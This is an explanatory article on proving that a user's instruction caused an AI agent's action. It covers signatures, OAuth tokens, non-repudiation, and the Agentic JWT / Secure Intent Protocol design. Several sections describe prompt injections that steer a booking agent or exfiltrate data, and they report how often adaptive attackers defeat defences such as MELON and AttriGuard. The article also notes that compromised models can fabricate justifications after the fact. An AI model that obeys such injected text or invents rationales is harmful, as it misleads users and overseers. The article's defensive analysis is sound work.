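# Cryptographic binding of user intent to AI agent actions, and whether plausible deniability can be closed

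## What would it take to prove that a user's instruction led to an agent's action?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. It can use other software to search, send email, change files or pay for things. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps and turns them into exact commands. When a command costs money or does harm, often nobody can prove who authorised it. The user can blame the agent, the company that runs the agent can blame the user, and the company that built it can blame a web page the agent read along the way. Each has plausible deniability, meaning they can deny having caused or authorised the action because nobody can prove otherwise.

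A user who denies having asked for an agent's action may be telling the truth. The agent may have bought the wrong thing after reading a malicious page, or the user may regret the purchase. The user will say the same thing in either case, and without evidence a bank or a court cannot tell which happened. Honest users therefore have as much to gain from proof as the companies that deal with them.

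### One booking, from sentence to charge

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get permission to act, gives an example. A user types "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday", and the request carries a limit of USD 1,500. An orchestrator, the planning agent, hands the job to a sub-agent that has a flight search tool and a payment tool. The cheapest fare the search returns is USD 847. Three minutes into the session, the sub-agent calls the payment tool, and the payment service charges the user's stored card.

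The purchase involves five parties: the user, the operator (the organisation that runs the agent and sets its rules), the orchestrator, the sub-agent and the payment service. The user typed "book the cheapest flight", without giving a price. The payment service received a credential and a command to charge a particular card USD 847 to pay an airline. It receives the user's sentence only if the system was built to pass it along. Surapani and colleagues find that, with existing standards, the sub-agent can identify itself to the payment service and a credential can cap the amount. But the credential does not carry the chain of authority from the user to the sub-agent, and they found no standard way to represent the step from the user's instruction to "charge exactly USD 847".

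Real deployments have the same problem. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the firm Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Some of the other 72% can presumably do so in some of their environments.

### Hashes, MACs and signatures

Most proposed remedies use the same few cryptographic tools, which differ a good deal in what they can prove to an outsider.

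A hash function turns any text or file into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits whether the input is one byte or many gigabytes, and changing a single bit of the input gives a radically different result, according to IEEE's explainer *Cryptographic Hash Function*. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also expects that, for an approved hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives an output chosen in advance, or two inputs that give the same output. If a bank holds the hash of the Tokyo instruction and someone later shows it a version with "Toronto" in it, the bank can recompute the hash and see the mismatch. But anybody can compute a hash of any text without a secret, so the bank can use a match to confirm that the text is the same, but not to identify who wrote it.

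A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key *k*, held in this case by both the user's app and the operator's server. The app computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) for the message *m* and sends *m* and *t* to the server. The server recomputes the tag from *k* and *m* and accepts the message if the two tags match. Someone without the key cannot produce the right tag, so a match shows that the message came from a holder of the key and that nobody changed it on the way.

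Suppose the operator shows a judge the message "book any flight up to USD 1,500" with a valid tag, and the user denies having sent it. The judge can check the tag, but the operator also holds *k* and could have made the tag itself. Jones (2015) explains in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, a standard format for protecting small web messages, that if only two parties know the key, a recipient that knows it did not create the message can infer that the other party did, but cannot prove this to a third party. NIST accordingly says that MACs provide authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation, the field's term for protection against false denial.

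A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. To sign a record *m*, software typically hashes it and then applies the private key to the hash, which produces a signature *s*. Anyone can run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) to check whether the signature is valid. Because this check doesn't require the private key, the operator in the dispute can verify the user's signature but cannot forge one. IEEE's *non repudiation* identifies this asymmetry as what non-repudiation needs. Most of the definitions in NIST's *digital signature* apply only to a proper implementation, and the conditions there also include "a supporting infrastructure and policy". As part of that infrastructure, someone has to vouch that the public key belongs to the user.

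The name "JWS Signature" can mislead because the format that Jones specifies uses it for a field that can hold either a MAC or a true signature. Anyone relying on a "signed" token as evidence has to check the algorithm first. For example, HS256 marks a MAC and RS256 marks a signature.

### Access tokens and OAuth

Agents commonly get their permissions through OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles: the user, who owns the account; the client, an application that acts for the user; the authorization server, which issues access tokens; and the resource server, which carries out the client's requests. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The printing service asks for permission, the user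 approves at the authorization server, and the printing service exchanges that approval for an access token, a string that represents permission with a certain scope and lifetime. The printing service then sends the token to the photo site, which checks it and returns the photos. In the flight example, the agent is the client and the payment service is the resource server. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

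Approving a photo printer comes close to approving what it will do, because it runs fixed code, but an agent decides what to do after the user has approved it. A token with the scope "payments" and a lifetime of an hour is evidence that the user let this client make payments during that hour, but it does not record the instruction about Tokyo. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) lists the missing link from user intent to agent action as a separate threat that enables plausible deniability.

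### Key-level and intent-level non-repudiation

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) describes non-repudiation as a service that protects against false denial of involvement in an exchange, especially a communication. The service provides evidence that someone can store and later show to a third party, but it can't stop anyone from making a denial. The parties have to plan for this evidence, because they can't go back for a signature once the denial has begun. Shirey presents a six-phase scheme from earlier work by Ford, in which someone requests evidence before the critical action and a process involving the potential denier generates it as the action happens. The parties then transfer, verify and keep the evidence, and produce it if there is a dispute.

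In that scheme, the critical action is the communication itself. If a customer signs an order and then denies having sent it, the customer is disputing the same thing they signed. With an agent, the user sends a sentence, a language model works on it for three minutes, and the user later disputes a charge. Even a perfect signature on the sentence is evidence only about the sentence, and doesn't show that it led to the charge.

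Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-repudiation. Key-level non-repudiation (their term is "key-holder") is proof, which a third party can check, that the holder of a private key signed a given record. They consider this reliably achievable. Intent-level non-repudiation is proof that a person understood and intended the specific action that followed. They call this an open problem because the agent gets from the approved task to the final command through probabilistic reasoning, which leaves no cryptographic record of the steps in between.

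Official usage blurs the distinction between proving that a key was used and proving that a person approved something. NIST's entry for *non-repudiation* lists eleven definitions from different documents. The one from the federal signature standard concerns data that originated from "a specific entity in possession of the private key". Another, from NIST's catalogue of security controls, concerns an individual who falsely denies an action, such as sending a message or approving information. A system can fully meet the signature standard's definition and still leave it quite uncertain what any individual approved. Shirey separates the technical question of whether the matching private key made the signature from the legal question of how well one can establish who possessed or controlled that key, but neither question covers what the person understood.

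If intent-level proof means proving that the user intended the exact action, it is impossible for any task worth delegating. The user could not have intended a charge of exactly USD 847, because nobody had found that fare when the user typed the instruction. The user intended a rule for choosing a flight, so a sensible standard must require proof that the charge falls under that rule and that the rule led to the charge.

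### The five claims

It helps to break a full proof into five separate claims, each of which answers a different denial.

| Claim | What the proof must show | The denial it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key | The user's key signed a record | "I never said that" |
| Person | The user saw and meant what the key signed | "I did not see that" |
| Delivery | The acting agent received it unaltered | "The agent got something else" |
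| Cause | The action followed from it and not from other text | "It was hijacked" |
| Fit | The action lies within what it meant | "That is not what I meant" |

Key-level non-repudiation establishes the key claim and stops there. Intent-level non-repudiation needs the other four as well.

If the user logged in with a password and typed the Tokyo sentence into a chat window, they signed nothing with a key of their own. The operator's database may hold the only copy, and the operator could have edited it. If the user says "I never said that", the operator has little more than its own word to offer in reply. If the user's phone instead signs a record containing the sentence, the limit of USD 1,500, the time and a unique identifier, anyone with the public key can check the record, and the flat denial fails. As Jones notes, a recipient can use the identifier to verify that the same message has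 not arrived before. Without it, somebody could replay a single signed instruction and buy two tickets.

The claim about the person is harder to prove, because the same signature would verify if a thief or a child had the phone, or if malware had asked it to sign. The phone's rightful owner may also say "I did not see that" after pressing "confirm" on a screen that showed "Tokyo, cheapest fare" while the underlying record also allowed non-refundable tickets. Signature verification gives the same result in all these cases, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how the phone unlocks the key and what its screen displayed at the time of signing.

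Then the instruction has to reach the agent that acts on it. In the flight example this is the sub-agent, which may never receive the user's own words. Surapani and colleagues describe how systems compress, transform or lose context at each handover, as when an orchestrator summarises the task and gives a sub-agent part of the description, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. If the orchestrator passes on "buy the cheapest flight to Tokyo" and drops "next Tuesday", the sub-agent may book Thursday while correctly following the instruction it received. A hash of the original sentence would expose the change, but it would also flag a faithful paraphrase, and much of an orchestrator's work is paraphrasing.

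Suppose the sub-agent did receive the exact sentence. It also read search results, which may have included a page with hidden text telling agents to buy through a certain reseller (a prompt injection, or outside text that an agent follows as if its user had written it). To prove cause, an investigator must show that the charge came from the user's sentence and not from that page. Credentials can't show this because, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, a perfectly authenticated agent can act outside its mandate immediately after authentication. The investigator also can't settle the question by running the agent again, since agent outputs are not reproducible bit for bit. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) builds this limit into its definition of agent non-repudiation.

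A program can easily check parts of the fit claim, such as whether 847 is less than 1,500 and whether the destination is Tokyo. "Cheapest" is less clear because it leaves open which airlines to compare, whether to include a suitcase, and how many hours in transit are acceptable. "Next Tuesday" can mean the coming Tuesday or the one after it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that selected agent actions should carry a compact cryptographic certificate, made before the action, that a formal specification holds. It argues that checking where a message came from, and logging afterwards, may not be enough to tell whether an action is authorised and correct. Such a certificate would work well for the price limit. For "cheapest", somebody must first write down what the word means, and a user who disagrees with that definition can still say it isn't what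 they meant.

It is easy to confuse whether an instruction caused an action with whether the action fits the instruction, but either can be true without the other. If the hidden text steered the sub-agent to a reseller that happened to sell the cheapest Tuesday ticket, the purchase fits the instruction but was caused by the hidden text, and the user may never notice the hijacking. If the sub-agent followed only the user's words and booked a journey with a nineteen-hour stopover, the instruction caused the purchase, but whether the purchase fits is open to argument. That user has a complaint even though there was no attack.

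Anyone who wants to fully prove that the user is responsible for the charge must establish all five claims, while the user only has to show a gap in one. How much of this proof a court or card issuer would require is a separate question.

### Denials from the other side

The operator may also have something to deny. It writes the standing instructions that the orchestrator follows, and if those instructions favoured a partner airline, the operator may prefer to blame the user's loose wording. It also keeps the logs. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* defines agent non-repudiation to cover the operator too. For each action chosen in advance as one that must be accounted for, such as a tool call, message or file write, the record must bind together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs at the time, and the action's place in the session. Nobody,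 including the operator, can later deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. For the flight, such a system would prevent the operator from denying what the sub-agent received and what it sent to the payment service. It would not establish that the user wrote the original sentence, or which of the recorded inputs produced the charge.

The company that made the agent can deny responsibility for an action by attributing it to the operator's configuration, the user, or a web page that neither the operator nor the user controls. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers of authority, from the human user down to the tool, but do not include a separate layer for the company that trained the model.

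Merchants and payment services can also deny things, and a user's signature is of little use against their denials. Shirey distinguishes proof of origin, which protects a recipient against a sender who denies sending, from proof of receipt, which protects a sender against a recipient who denies receiving. A system can provide either without the other. The airline might deny offering the seat at USD 847, or claim that the request it received was for Wednesday. The payment service might deny receiving the limit of USD 1,500. To answer them, the user would need the airline's signature on the offer and the payment service's signature on a receipt that includes the limit.

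## Why is it hard to show which text caused an action?

A signed instruction and a receipt can show that the sub-agent received the user's sentence about Tokyo. They don't show that the sentence caused the payment, because before paying, the sub-agent had also read search results that may have contained hidden text.

### Valid credentials and hijacked reasoning

*AI Identity* gives an example in which an agent passes every authorisation check but still serves an attacker. After a prompt injection, the agent copies sensitive data out of a database. It runs in secure hardware, which confirms that the running code is the code that was loaded. It also presents a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it is authorised to read the database without revealing anything else. Both results are correct, but the attacker only had to supply text, and neither check covers how that text affected the agent's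 reasoning.

Rules about what an agent may do will catch a hijacking only if the hijacked action breaks one of them. If hidden text promotes a reseller and the agent buys a ticket there, the purchase may not break any rule. *AI Identity* makes the same point about behavioural contracts, which are rules that software enforces while an agent runs. An agent with the wrong objective passes as long as it satisfies each rule.

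Surapani and colleagues distinguish the delegation graph, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. The flight search tool appears in both because the sub-agent has authority to call it and then reads what it returns. Credentials document the delegation graph, but the cause claim concerns the provenance graph. Even a complete provenance graph would show only that the hidden text reached the sub-agent, not whether it had any effect.

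### One sequence of text

Before each step, the software around the model joins the operator's system prompt, the user's message, saved memories, web pages and tool results into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. This process generates commands, such as one to charge a card.

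Markers in the sequence indicate which text came from the user and which came from a web page. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the computation forces the model to take instructions only from the user's text. Each score can depend on everything before it. Even if an operator logs every input and output, the log won't show which input was decisive, because the model never produces that information.

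Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't establish which text caused the action. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that a compromised model can make up a justification for a malicious action afterwards.

Attention weights govern how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, but they can be misleading evidence of which text caused an action. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) measured them in cases where agents had called the wrong tool. In 80% of these failures, the model attended most to the description of the correct tool, compared with 21% expected by chance. Artificially shifting the attention changed the model's choices, so attention has some influence. But in these cases, an investigator who relied on the highest weight would usually have named a tool the agent didn't use. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) traces injections through the model's internal activations,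 which customers of closed models can't access.

### Running the model again

An investigator with the complete saved context can feed it to the same model and see whether the same tool call comes out. If it does, the operator probably didn't invent the call.

The same input can give different outputs, however. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. An operator can switch this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the most probable token is always chosen. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial model services still give varying results at that setting. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Servers process many customers'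 requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests arrive at once. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and all later text then builds on that token. *DiFR* cites a test in which 1,000 identical runs of Qwen-3-235B at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs. For a booking, this may matter less than it seems, since all 80 outputs could contain the same purchase in different words.

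Recent work shows that exact repetition is possible. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a system deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler always give scores that match to the last bit. Qin and colleagues tested the reproducible modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. On the small model Gemma3-4B, all four configurations failed in every category of test. In one SGLang configuration, the scores from generating text token by token matched the scores from feeding in the same text all at once in only 3 of 384 comparisons. This matters because feeding in the finished text is the quick way to check a saved run. Qin and colleagues then built their own engine, with machine-checked proofs of its main parts, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

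Reproducible inference is slower. The Vosti engine, for example, is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for reproducible output can force every request in its batch onto slower code, which cut throughput by 56%, and that reproducible inference is largely confined to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) gets 15% to 324% more throughput than the usual reproducible method by controlling how the server groups its requests. Most services today don't repeat outputs bit for bit, but an operator who expects disputes can choose to run reproducible inference.

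An outsider faces a further obstacle because replay requires the model's weights, the full context and the random seed. Karvonen and colleagues find that when a verifier has all three, over 98% of tokens match exactly, even on ordinary servers. Their method uses the remaining differences to detect a provider that has secretly swapped in a compressed model. For closed models, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. The proof establishes that the provider holds a computation that generated the response and is consistent with a model and hidden prompts the provider committed to earlier. Producing the proof for a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

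Both methods target cheating that affects many tokens, such as running a cheaper model. Under Song's default settings, a response can pass even if just under half of its tokens break the sampling rule. A provider can lower that threshold to a tenth, but each proof then takes 2,073 random checks instead of 315. Song's guarantee explicitly excludes small changes to the output, but a dispute over a flight may depend on the few tokens that spell the reseller's name.

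Even a perfect replay doesn't show which part of the context caused the purchase. Suppose the investigator feeds in the system prompt, the user's sentence and the search results with the hidden text, and the agent makes the same purchase. This proves only that the context as a whole led to it.

### Taking a piece of the context away

To isolate one text, researchers remove or weaken it and see whether the action changes. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, put a number on the change. Let *C* be the full context, *X* one piece of it and *Y* the action that the agent proposes. The influence of *X* on *Y* is

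Δ<sub>X</sub>(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X),

where P(Y | C) is the probability that the model gives to the action when it has the full context. To take invented numbers, suppose a purchase through the reseller has a probability of 0.90 with everything present, 0.85 without the user's message and 0.01 without the web page. The user's message then scores log(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06, and the page scores log(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5. Kim and colleagues divide each score by the length of the action, and in their default setting the system cleans any outside text that scores higher than the user's request. They tested it with Gemini 3 Pro against an attacker that read the conversation and adapted to it. The share of successful attacks fell from 89% to 4%, while the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell only from 74% to 71%.

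Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities, so Kim and colleagues compute them with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B. This works well for blocking attacks. But it limits the scores' use as evidence, because they measure the page's effect on Gemma, and a different model made the disputed purchase.

Text can also keep influencing the agent after it is removed. After reading the page, the agent may have written in its notes that it should use the reseller. If the investigator deletes the page but keeps the notes, the agent may still make the purchase, and the page will wrongly appear to have had no effect. Kim and colleagues therefore blank out the agent's reasoning from the first suspicious text onwards. Without that step, the average share of successful attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

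*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the user's message with a neutral task, keeps the tool results, runs the agent again and compares the tool calls. If a similar call appears without the user's request, the outside text was apparently enough to produce it, and the system reports an attack. Combined with extra prompting against injections, MELON let 0.32% of attacks succeed on GPT-4o. In later tests by He and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an automated attacker with full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts per case succeeded in 50 of 61 cases. Because MELON looks for calls that appear without the user's request, it could miss injected text that takes effect only in combination with that request.

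AttriGuard, built by He and colleagues, keeps the outside text but rewords it to read less like a command. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report ..." AttriGuard then reruns the current step, holding all of the agent's earlier actions fixed so that small differences in planning can't accumulate. If the proposed tool call doesn't reappear, the system blocks it. The same kind of attacker beat AttriGuard in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 on Llama 3.3 70B.

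These figures measure how often a defence stops an attack, not how often it identifies the right cause. A defence that blocked every attack could still wrongly identify many harmless pages as causes. He and colleagues found some of these errors with Llama 3.3 70B on travel tasks, where the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by roughly 20%. They attribute the drop to the length of these tasks, which take up to 18 tool calls. The model's choices varied between runs even without an attack, and AttriGuard sometimes misclassified this variation as outside influence.

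*ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies why agents fail, separates an effect from chance by replaying recorded runs. It returns to a chosen step, replaces the agent's action there and lets the agent continue five times. It then repeats the procedure with the original action put back, as a placebo, and counts only the difference between the two sets of runs as an effect. An investigator could test a web page's influence the same way, by running the agent several times with the page and several times without it. Five runs of each would be too few to detect a weak influence, because each run shifts the result by 20 percentage points.

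ReplayRCA also relies on a simulated environment that it can restore exactly. An investigator can't restore last month's airfares, and would need saved copies of what the agent read. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses such a log to study search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents returned by a search, keeps everything before that step identical and attributes any later difference to the missing document. That conclusion is safe if the model always gives the same output for the same input, or if there are enough runs to average out chance.

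### Removing the user's message, then the web page

In the flight example, an investigator could try both removals on the step where the sub-agent decides to pay. Here we assume that randomness is controlled and that each result is stable.

| Removed | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's message | No purchase | The purchase depended on the user's request | Whether hidden text chose the seller |
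| User's message | Same purchase | The remaining text was enough | Whether that text was hostile or only repeated the request |
| Web page | No purchase, or a different one | The page made a difference | Whether it did so as a fare listing or as a command |
| Web page | Same purchase | The purchase did not depend on this page | Whether other text carried the same command |

An investigator who tests for hijacking by deleting the user's message must also remove every copy and paraphrase of the request. Otherwise, the purchase may still go ahead because the sub-agent's context contains the orchestrator's faithful summary, "buy the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday", and this can be mistaken for hijacking. Plain deletion is also a poor test because, as Zhu and colleagues found, a model left with only tool results may treat them as examples and make arbitrary calls that look plausible. MELON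 therefore replaces the user's request with a neutral task.

A more basic problem with removing the web page is that even an honest purchase should depend on it, because the user asked for the cheapest flight and the page lists the fares. Both an honest purchase at USD 847 and a hijacked one would disappear with the page, so removing it can't distinguish them. Removing only the hidden text and leaving the fares would be better, but then somebody has to decide which sentences are information and which are commands. "Fares from this reseller include all fees" could be a useful fact or a nudge, depending on whether it is true and who put it there.

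### When several texts were needed

Different features of the purchase may have different causes. The user's sentence explains why the agent bought a ticket at all, the fare listing explains the price, and the hidden text explains the choice of reseller. Because the question "what caused the purchase?" has at least three answers, a claim about cause has to name the feature in dispute, such as the choice of seller, so that an investigator can give a definite answer.

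Even then, more than one text may have caused the action. Suppose the operator's system prompt tells the agent to prefer partner airlines, and a web page falsely lists an airline as a partner. Removing either text makes the agent pick a different airline, so the removal test assigns the full effect to each. Or suppose two web pages carry the same hidden command. Removing either one changes nothing, so the test assigns no effect to either, although together they caused the purchase. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss effects that appear only when several texts change together, and that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction so thinly that no single text stands out. They expect this to be hard in practice, because the effect of natural-language instructions tends to be concentrated in a few places.

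They suggest tests on groups of texts as a next step, including approximations of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method adds the texts one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each text the average of what it added. If two texts are both necessary, each adds the whole effect when it comes second and nothing when it comes first, so each gets one half. If either text is sufficient alone, each adds the whole effect only when it comes first, and again each gets one half. The shares now add up to the whole effect, but they are the same in both cases, so a court can't tell from them whether the purchase would have happened without the operator's instruction. An exact calculation also has to consider every combination of texts, which means 1,024 versions of the context for ten texts.

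Another difficulty is that some outside influence is legitimate. He et al. define a tool call as driven by outside text if it requires influence from that text "beyond what is warranted by" the user's task. In their example, a user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language determines who gets the email, as the user wanted. If the page leads the agent to email Carol instead, it has had more influence than the task warrants. To apply this definition, an investigator must first work out what the task allowed, which is the subject of the fit claim.

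Sometimes the user delegates the whole decision to whoever controls a text. A user who writes "book whatever this travel blog recommends" has given the blog's author authority over the purchase. A removal test would correctly show that the blog determined the booking, but the user would still have authorised it. In their main benchmark, He and colleagues exclude such cases, for example a request to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. They also exclude attacks that only affect written answers, and the two exclusions together removed 62 of the 944 attack cases.

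### Limiting what can influence an action

Some systems restrict in advance which text can affect an action, which leaves less to reconstruct afterwards. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) makes its plan from the user's request alone. Policies then control where each piece of data may go, and the system can ask the user to confirm a step. For the flight, the plan might be to search, select the lowest fare and pay. Hidden text in the search results can't add a step, but a false fare could still change which ticket the system selects.

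The restriction makes the agent less useful, because many tasks require it to change its plan after reading something. In He and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL stopped every attack in the standard set but completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% for an agent without a defence. Under one of the attacks, the average time per task rose from 11 seconds to 165. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of tasks that change along the way, and CaMeL completed none of them.

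Fides, by Costa and colleagues (2025), tracks the trustworthiness of data as it moves through the agent. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, Fides can hide untrusted tool results from the main model and have a quarantined model inspect them and answer in a fixed format. It formally guarantees noninterference, meaning that changes in untrusted data can't affect the protected part of the system. Some of its policies deliberately allow untrusted data a limited influence, since an agent that could learn nothing from outside text would be of little use for finding flights.

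Jiang and colleagues' system, PerMIT, protects an agent's long-term memory while letting the agent change its plans. It trusts only what the user typed and what someone has accepted at a confirmation gate. Everything from tools and web pages enters memory as untrusted. A quarantined model with no tools can read that material, but the main model gets only opaque references to it. When the agent tries to open a reference, the gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

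Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design and have checked the core of both by computer. Under the first, Action Integrity, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool, such as a payment tool, is either an exact value that the user typed or a value that the user accepted, byte for byte, for that tool. In the flight example, the user typed "Tokyo" but not 847, the seller's name or the date in the airline's format, so those three values must pass the gate before reaching the payment tool.

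The theorem guarantees less than approval of a purchase. Once the user has accepted a value, that acceptance can be reused, and it doesn't bind the value to a task, a purpose, a time or the other arguments of the call. If the user has accepted two amounts and two sellers for the same payment tool, the theorem permits either amount with either seller. To rule out the wrong pairing, the user would have to approve the exact action as a whole.

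The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, comes closer to the cause claim. Take two runs with the same starting state, the same typed input and the same random choices, but with any difference at all in the untrusted content. Write DT for everything that the gate displayed and every decision made there, and Beh for the main model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⟹ Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2).

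So hidden text can change what the agent does only by changing something at the gate. This holds for every possible hidden text, which no number of removal tests could show. It also avoids the problem of joint causes, since it doesn't matter how many untrusted texts contributed to the action if they all had to pass through the same gate.

The guarantee depends on the system labelling sources correctly and displaying values faithfully, and an outsider would need a signed transcript or secure hardware to know that the operator ran that system. It also doesn't ensure that the decisions made at the gate were good. A user may accept a reseller's name without realising that it came from hidden text, and the dispute then becomes about what the user saw and meant rather than what caused the action.

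Jiang and colleagues allow a language model, rather than a person, to make the gate's decisions. When models did so in their tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory, no attack succeeded. This is a strong result for security but weaker proof of what the user wanted, because the acceptance comes from another model that has read the untrusted value, and someone can ask what caused that model to accept it.

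## How does an intent token tie a request to a task?

An ordinary access token can show the payment service that the sub-agent may make payments, but it contains nothing about a flight to Tokyo. An intent token has extra fields that name the task, step or limits the authorization server issued it for, so the payment service has some evidence about the task before it charges the card.

Agentic JWT, the design in which Goswami lists plausible deniability as a threat, is a detailed attempt at such a token. It is named after the JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format made up of named fields in JSON, a text notation, usually with a signature or MAC over them. The design first appeared in a September 2025 paper. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) presents it again as an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's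 technical standards. The paper and the draft differ in several places that matter for evidence.

### The missing link as a threat

Goswami classifies threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft method that has a category for repudiation, or false denial. Two of the paper's twelve threats fall into this category. In T10, "Intent Origin Forgery", nobody can cryptographically prove which user intent led to an agent's action, which enables plausible deniability. Despite its name, T10 doesn't require forgery, because the attack vector Goswami gives is the lack of a cryptographic link. In T11, someone alters or forges the chain of agents to hide where an action began.

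The paper offers two remedies for T10. The first, A9, puts the delegation chain into the token and protects it with an HMAC, a common kind of MAC. According to Goswami, this guarantees that "complete provenance of every agent action can be cryptographically verified". The second, A10, is an append-only log that records every change in a workflow's state and when it happened.

In the June 2026 draft, A9 and A10 are still the remedies for T10, but their contents have changed. A9 is now "Intent Hash Binding", and A10 is a set of checks that the resource server makes at each step. The draft requires implementers to compute the intent hash over the intent token, which doesn't contain the user's words. The list of token fields has no field for the hash, and it also omits "workflow_hash", which the draft's definition of workflow binding relies on.

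### Registering agents and workflows

Before anyone books a flight, the operator registers its agents with the authorization server. Each agent's identity is its agent checksum, a hash of its prompt template, tools and settings. The draft gives this procedure:

1. Collect the agent's ID, its prompt template, the name, description and parameters of each tool, and settings such as the model name and temperature in one JSON object.
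2. Write the object in the canonical form of RFC 8785, a standard that fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the number formats. Without this step, two computers could write the same settings differently and get different hashes.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash and write it as 64 hexadecimal characters.

By default, the checksum covers each tool's description but not its code, so the operator could change what the payment tool does without changing the checksum. An optional "deep" checksum also covers the code, with comments and formatting removed.

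The authorization server recomputes the checksum from the submitted components and rejects the agent if the same checksum is already in its registry. Otherwise it stores the checksum and the agent's public key. The operator has to register the agent again after any change to its prompt, tools or settings, and the server then uses the latest version. The draft lets the server keep earlier versions for auditing but doesn't require it. If a user disputes a booking months later and the server has kept only the latest version, nobody can use the registry to check which prompt the old checksum was computed from.

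The draft's written procedure and its sample code also produce different checksums. The field named "prompt_template" in the procedure is named "prompt" in the code, and the code uses Python's default JSON format, which puts spaces where RFC 8785 allows none. These mistakes are easy to fix, but for now two careful programmers could compute different checksums for the same agent.

The operator also registers workflows, which are ordered lists of named steps. Each step can be mandatory, belong to a particular agent or require approval, which happens in a separate step called the approval gate. A workflow for the flight might be to search, select a fare, get approval and pay.

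### Requesting a token

When the sub-agent calls the payment service, a small library inside the operator's application, which Goswami calls the shim, intercepts the call. The shim computes the agent's checksum and sends it to the authorization server with the agent's ID, the requested permissions and the target service. It can also send the workflow, the current step, the completed steps and the agents that passed the job along. The request must include a credential, which can be an ordinary access token for the whole application.

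The server then makes these checks in order:

1. The request uses the new grant type, "agent_checksum".
2. The agent is in the registry.
3. The submitted checksum equals the latest registered one.
4. If the request turns on workflow checking, the workflow and step exist, this agent may perform the step, and the list of completed steps includes every earlier mandatory step and any approval gate that the step needs.

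If the request passes, the server creates and signs a token, which normally lasts five minutes. The draft says the server "SHOULD" also check that each agent in the chain had authority to delegate to the next. In internet standards, "SHOULD" allows exceptions, unlike "MUST".

The workflow check is weaker than it looks because the client decides whether it happens and supplies the list of completed steps. The setting that turns the check on is an optional part of the request and is off by default. In the draft's main example, an agent needs a person's approval before it patches some software, and the server confirms the approval by looking for the name of the approval gate in the client's list. An application that added the name without asking anyone would pass. One of the draft's diagrams shows the user approving the step at the authorization server, and a careful implementer could record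 the approval there, but the validation procedure doesn't include checking such a record.

### The token for the Tokyo flight

Filled in with invented values for the booking, the draft's token would look roughly like this:

| Field | Value for the flight | Where the value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | flight-booker | Client's request, checked against the registry |
| Audience | The payment service | Client's request |
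| Scope | payments:charge | Client's request, which the server can cut down |
| Issue time, expiry and token ID | Five minutes of validity and a unique ID | Authorization server |
| Key confirmation | The agent's public key, so that the service can demand a matching signature | Registration |
| Workflow and step | book-flight, pay | Client's request, checked only if workflow checking is on |
| Delegation chain | Hash of the agents' names | Client's list |
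| Step sequence | Hash of the steps' names | Client's list |
| Agent checksum | Hash of the agent's template, tools and settings | Client's request, checked against the registry |
| Registration ID | Number of the agent's registration | Registry |

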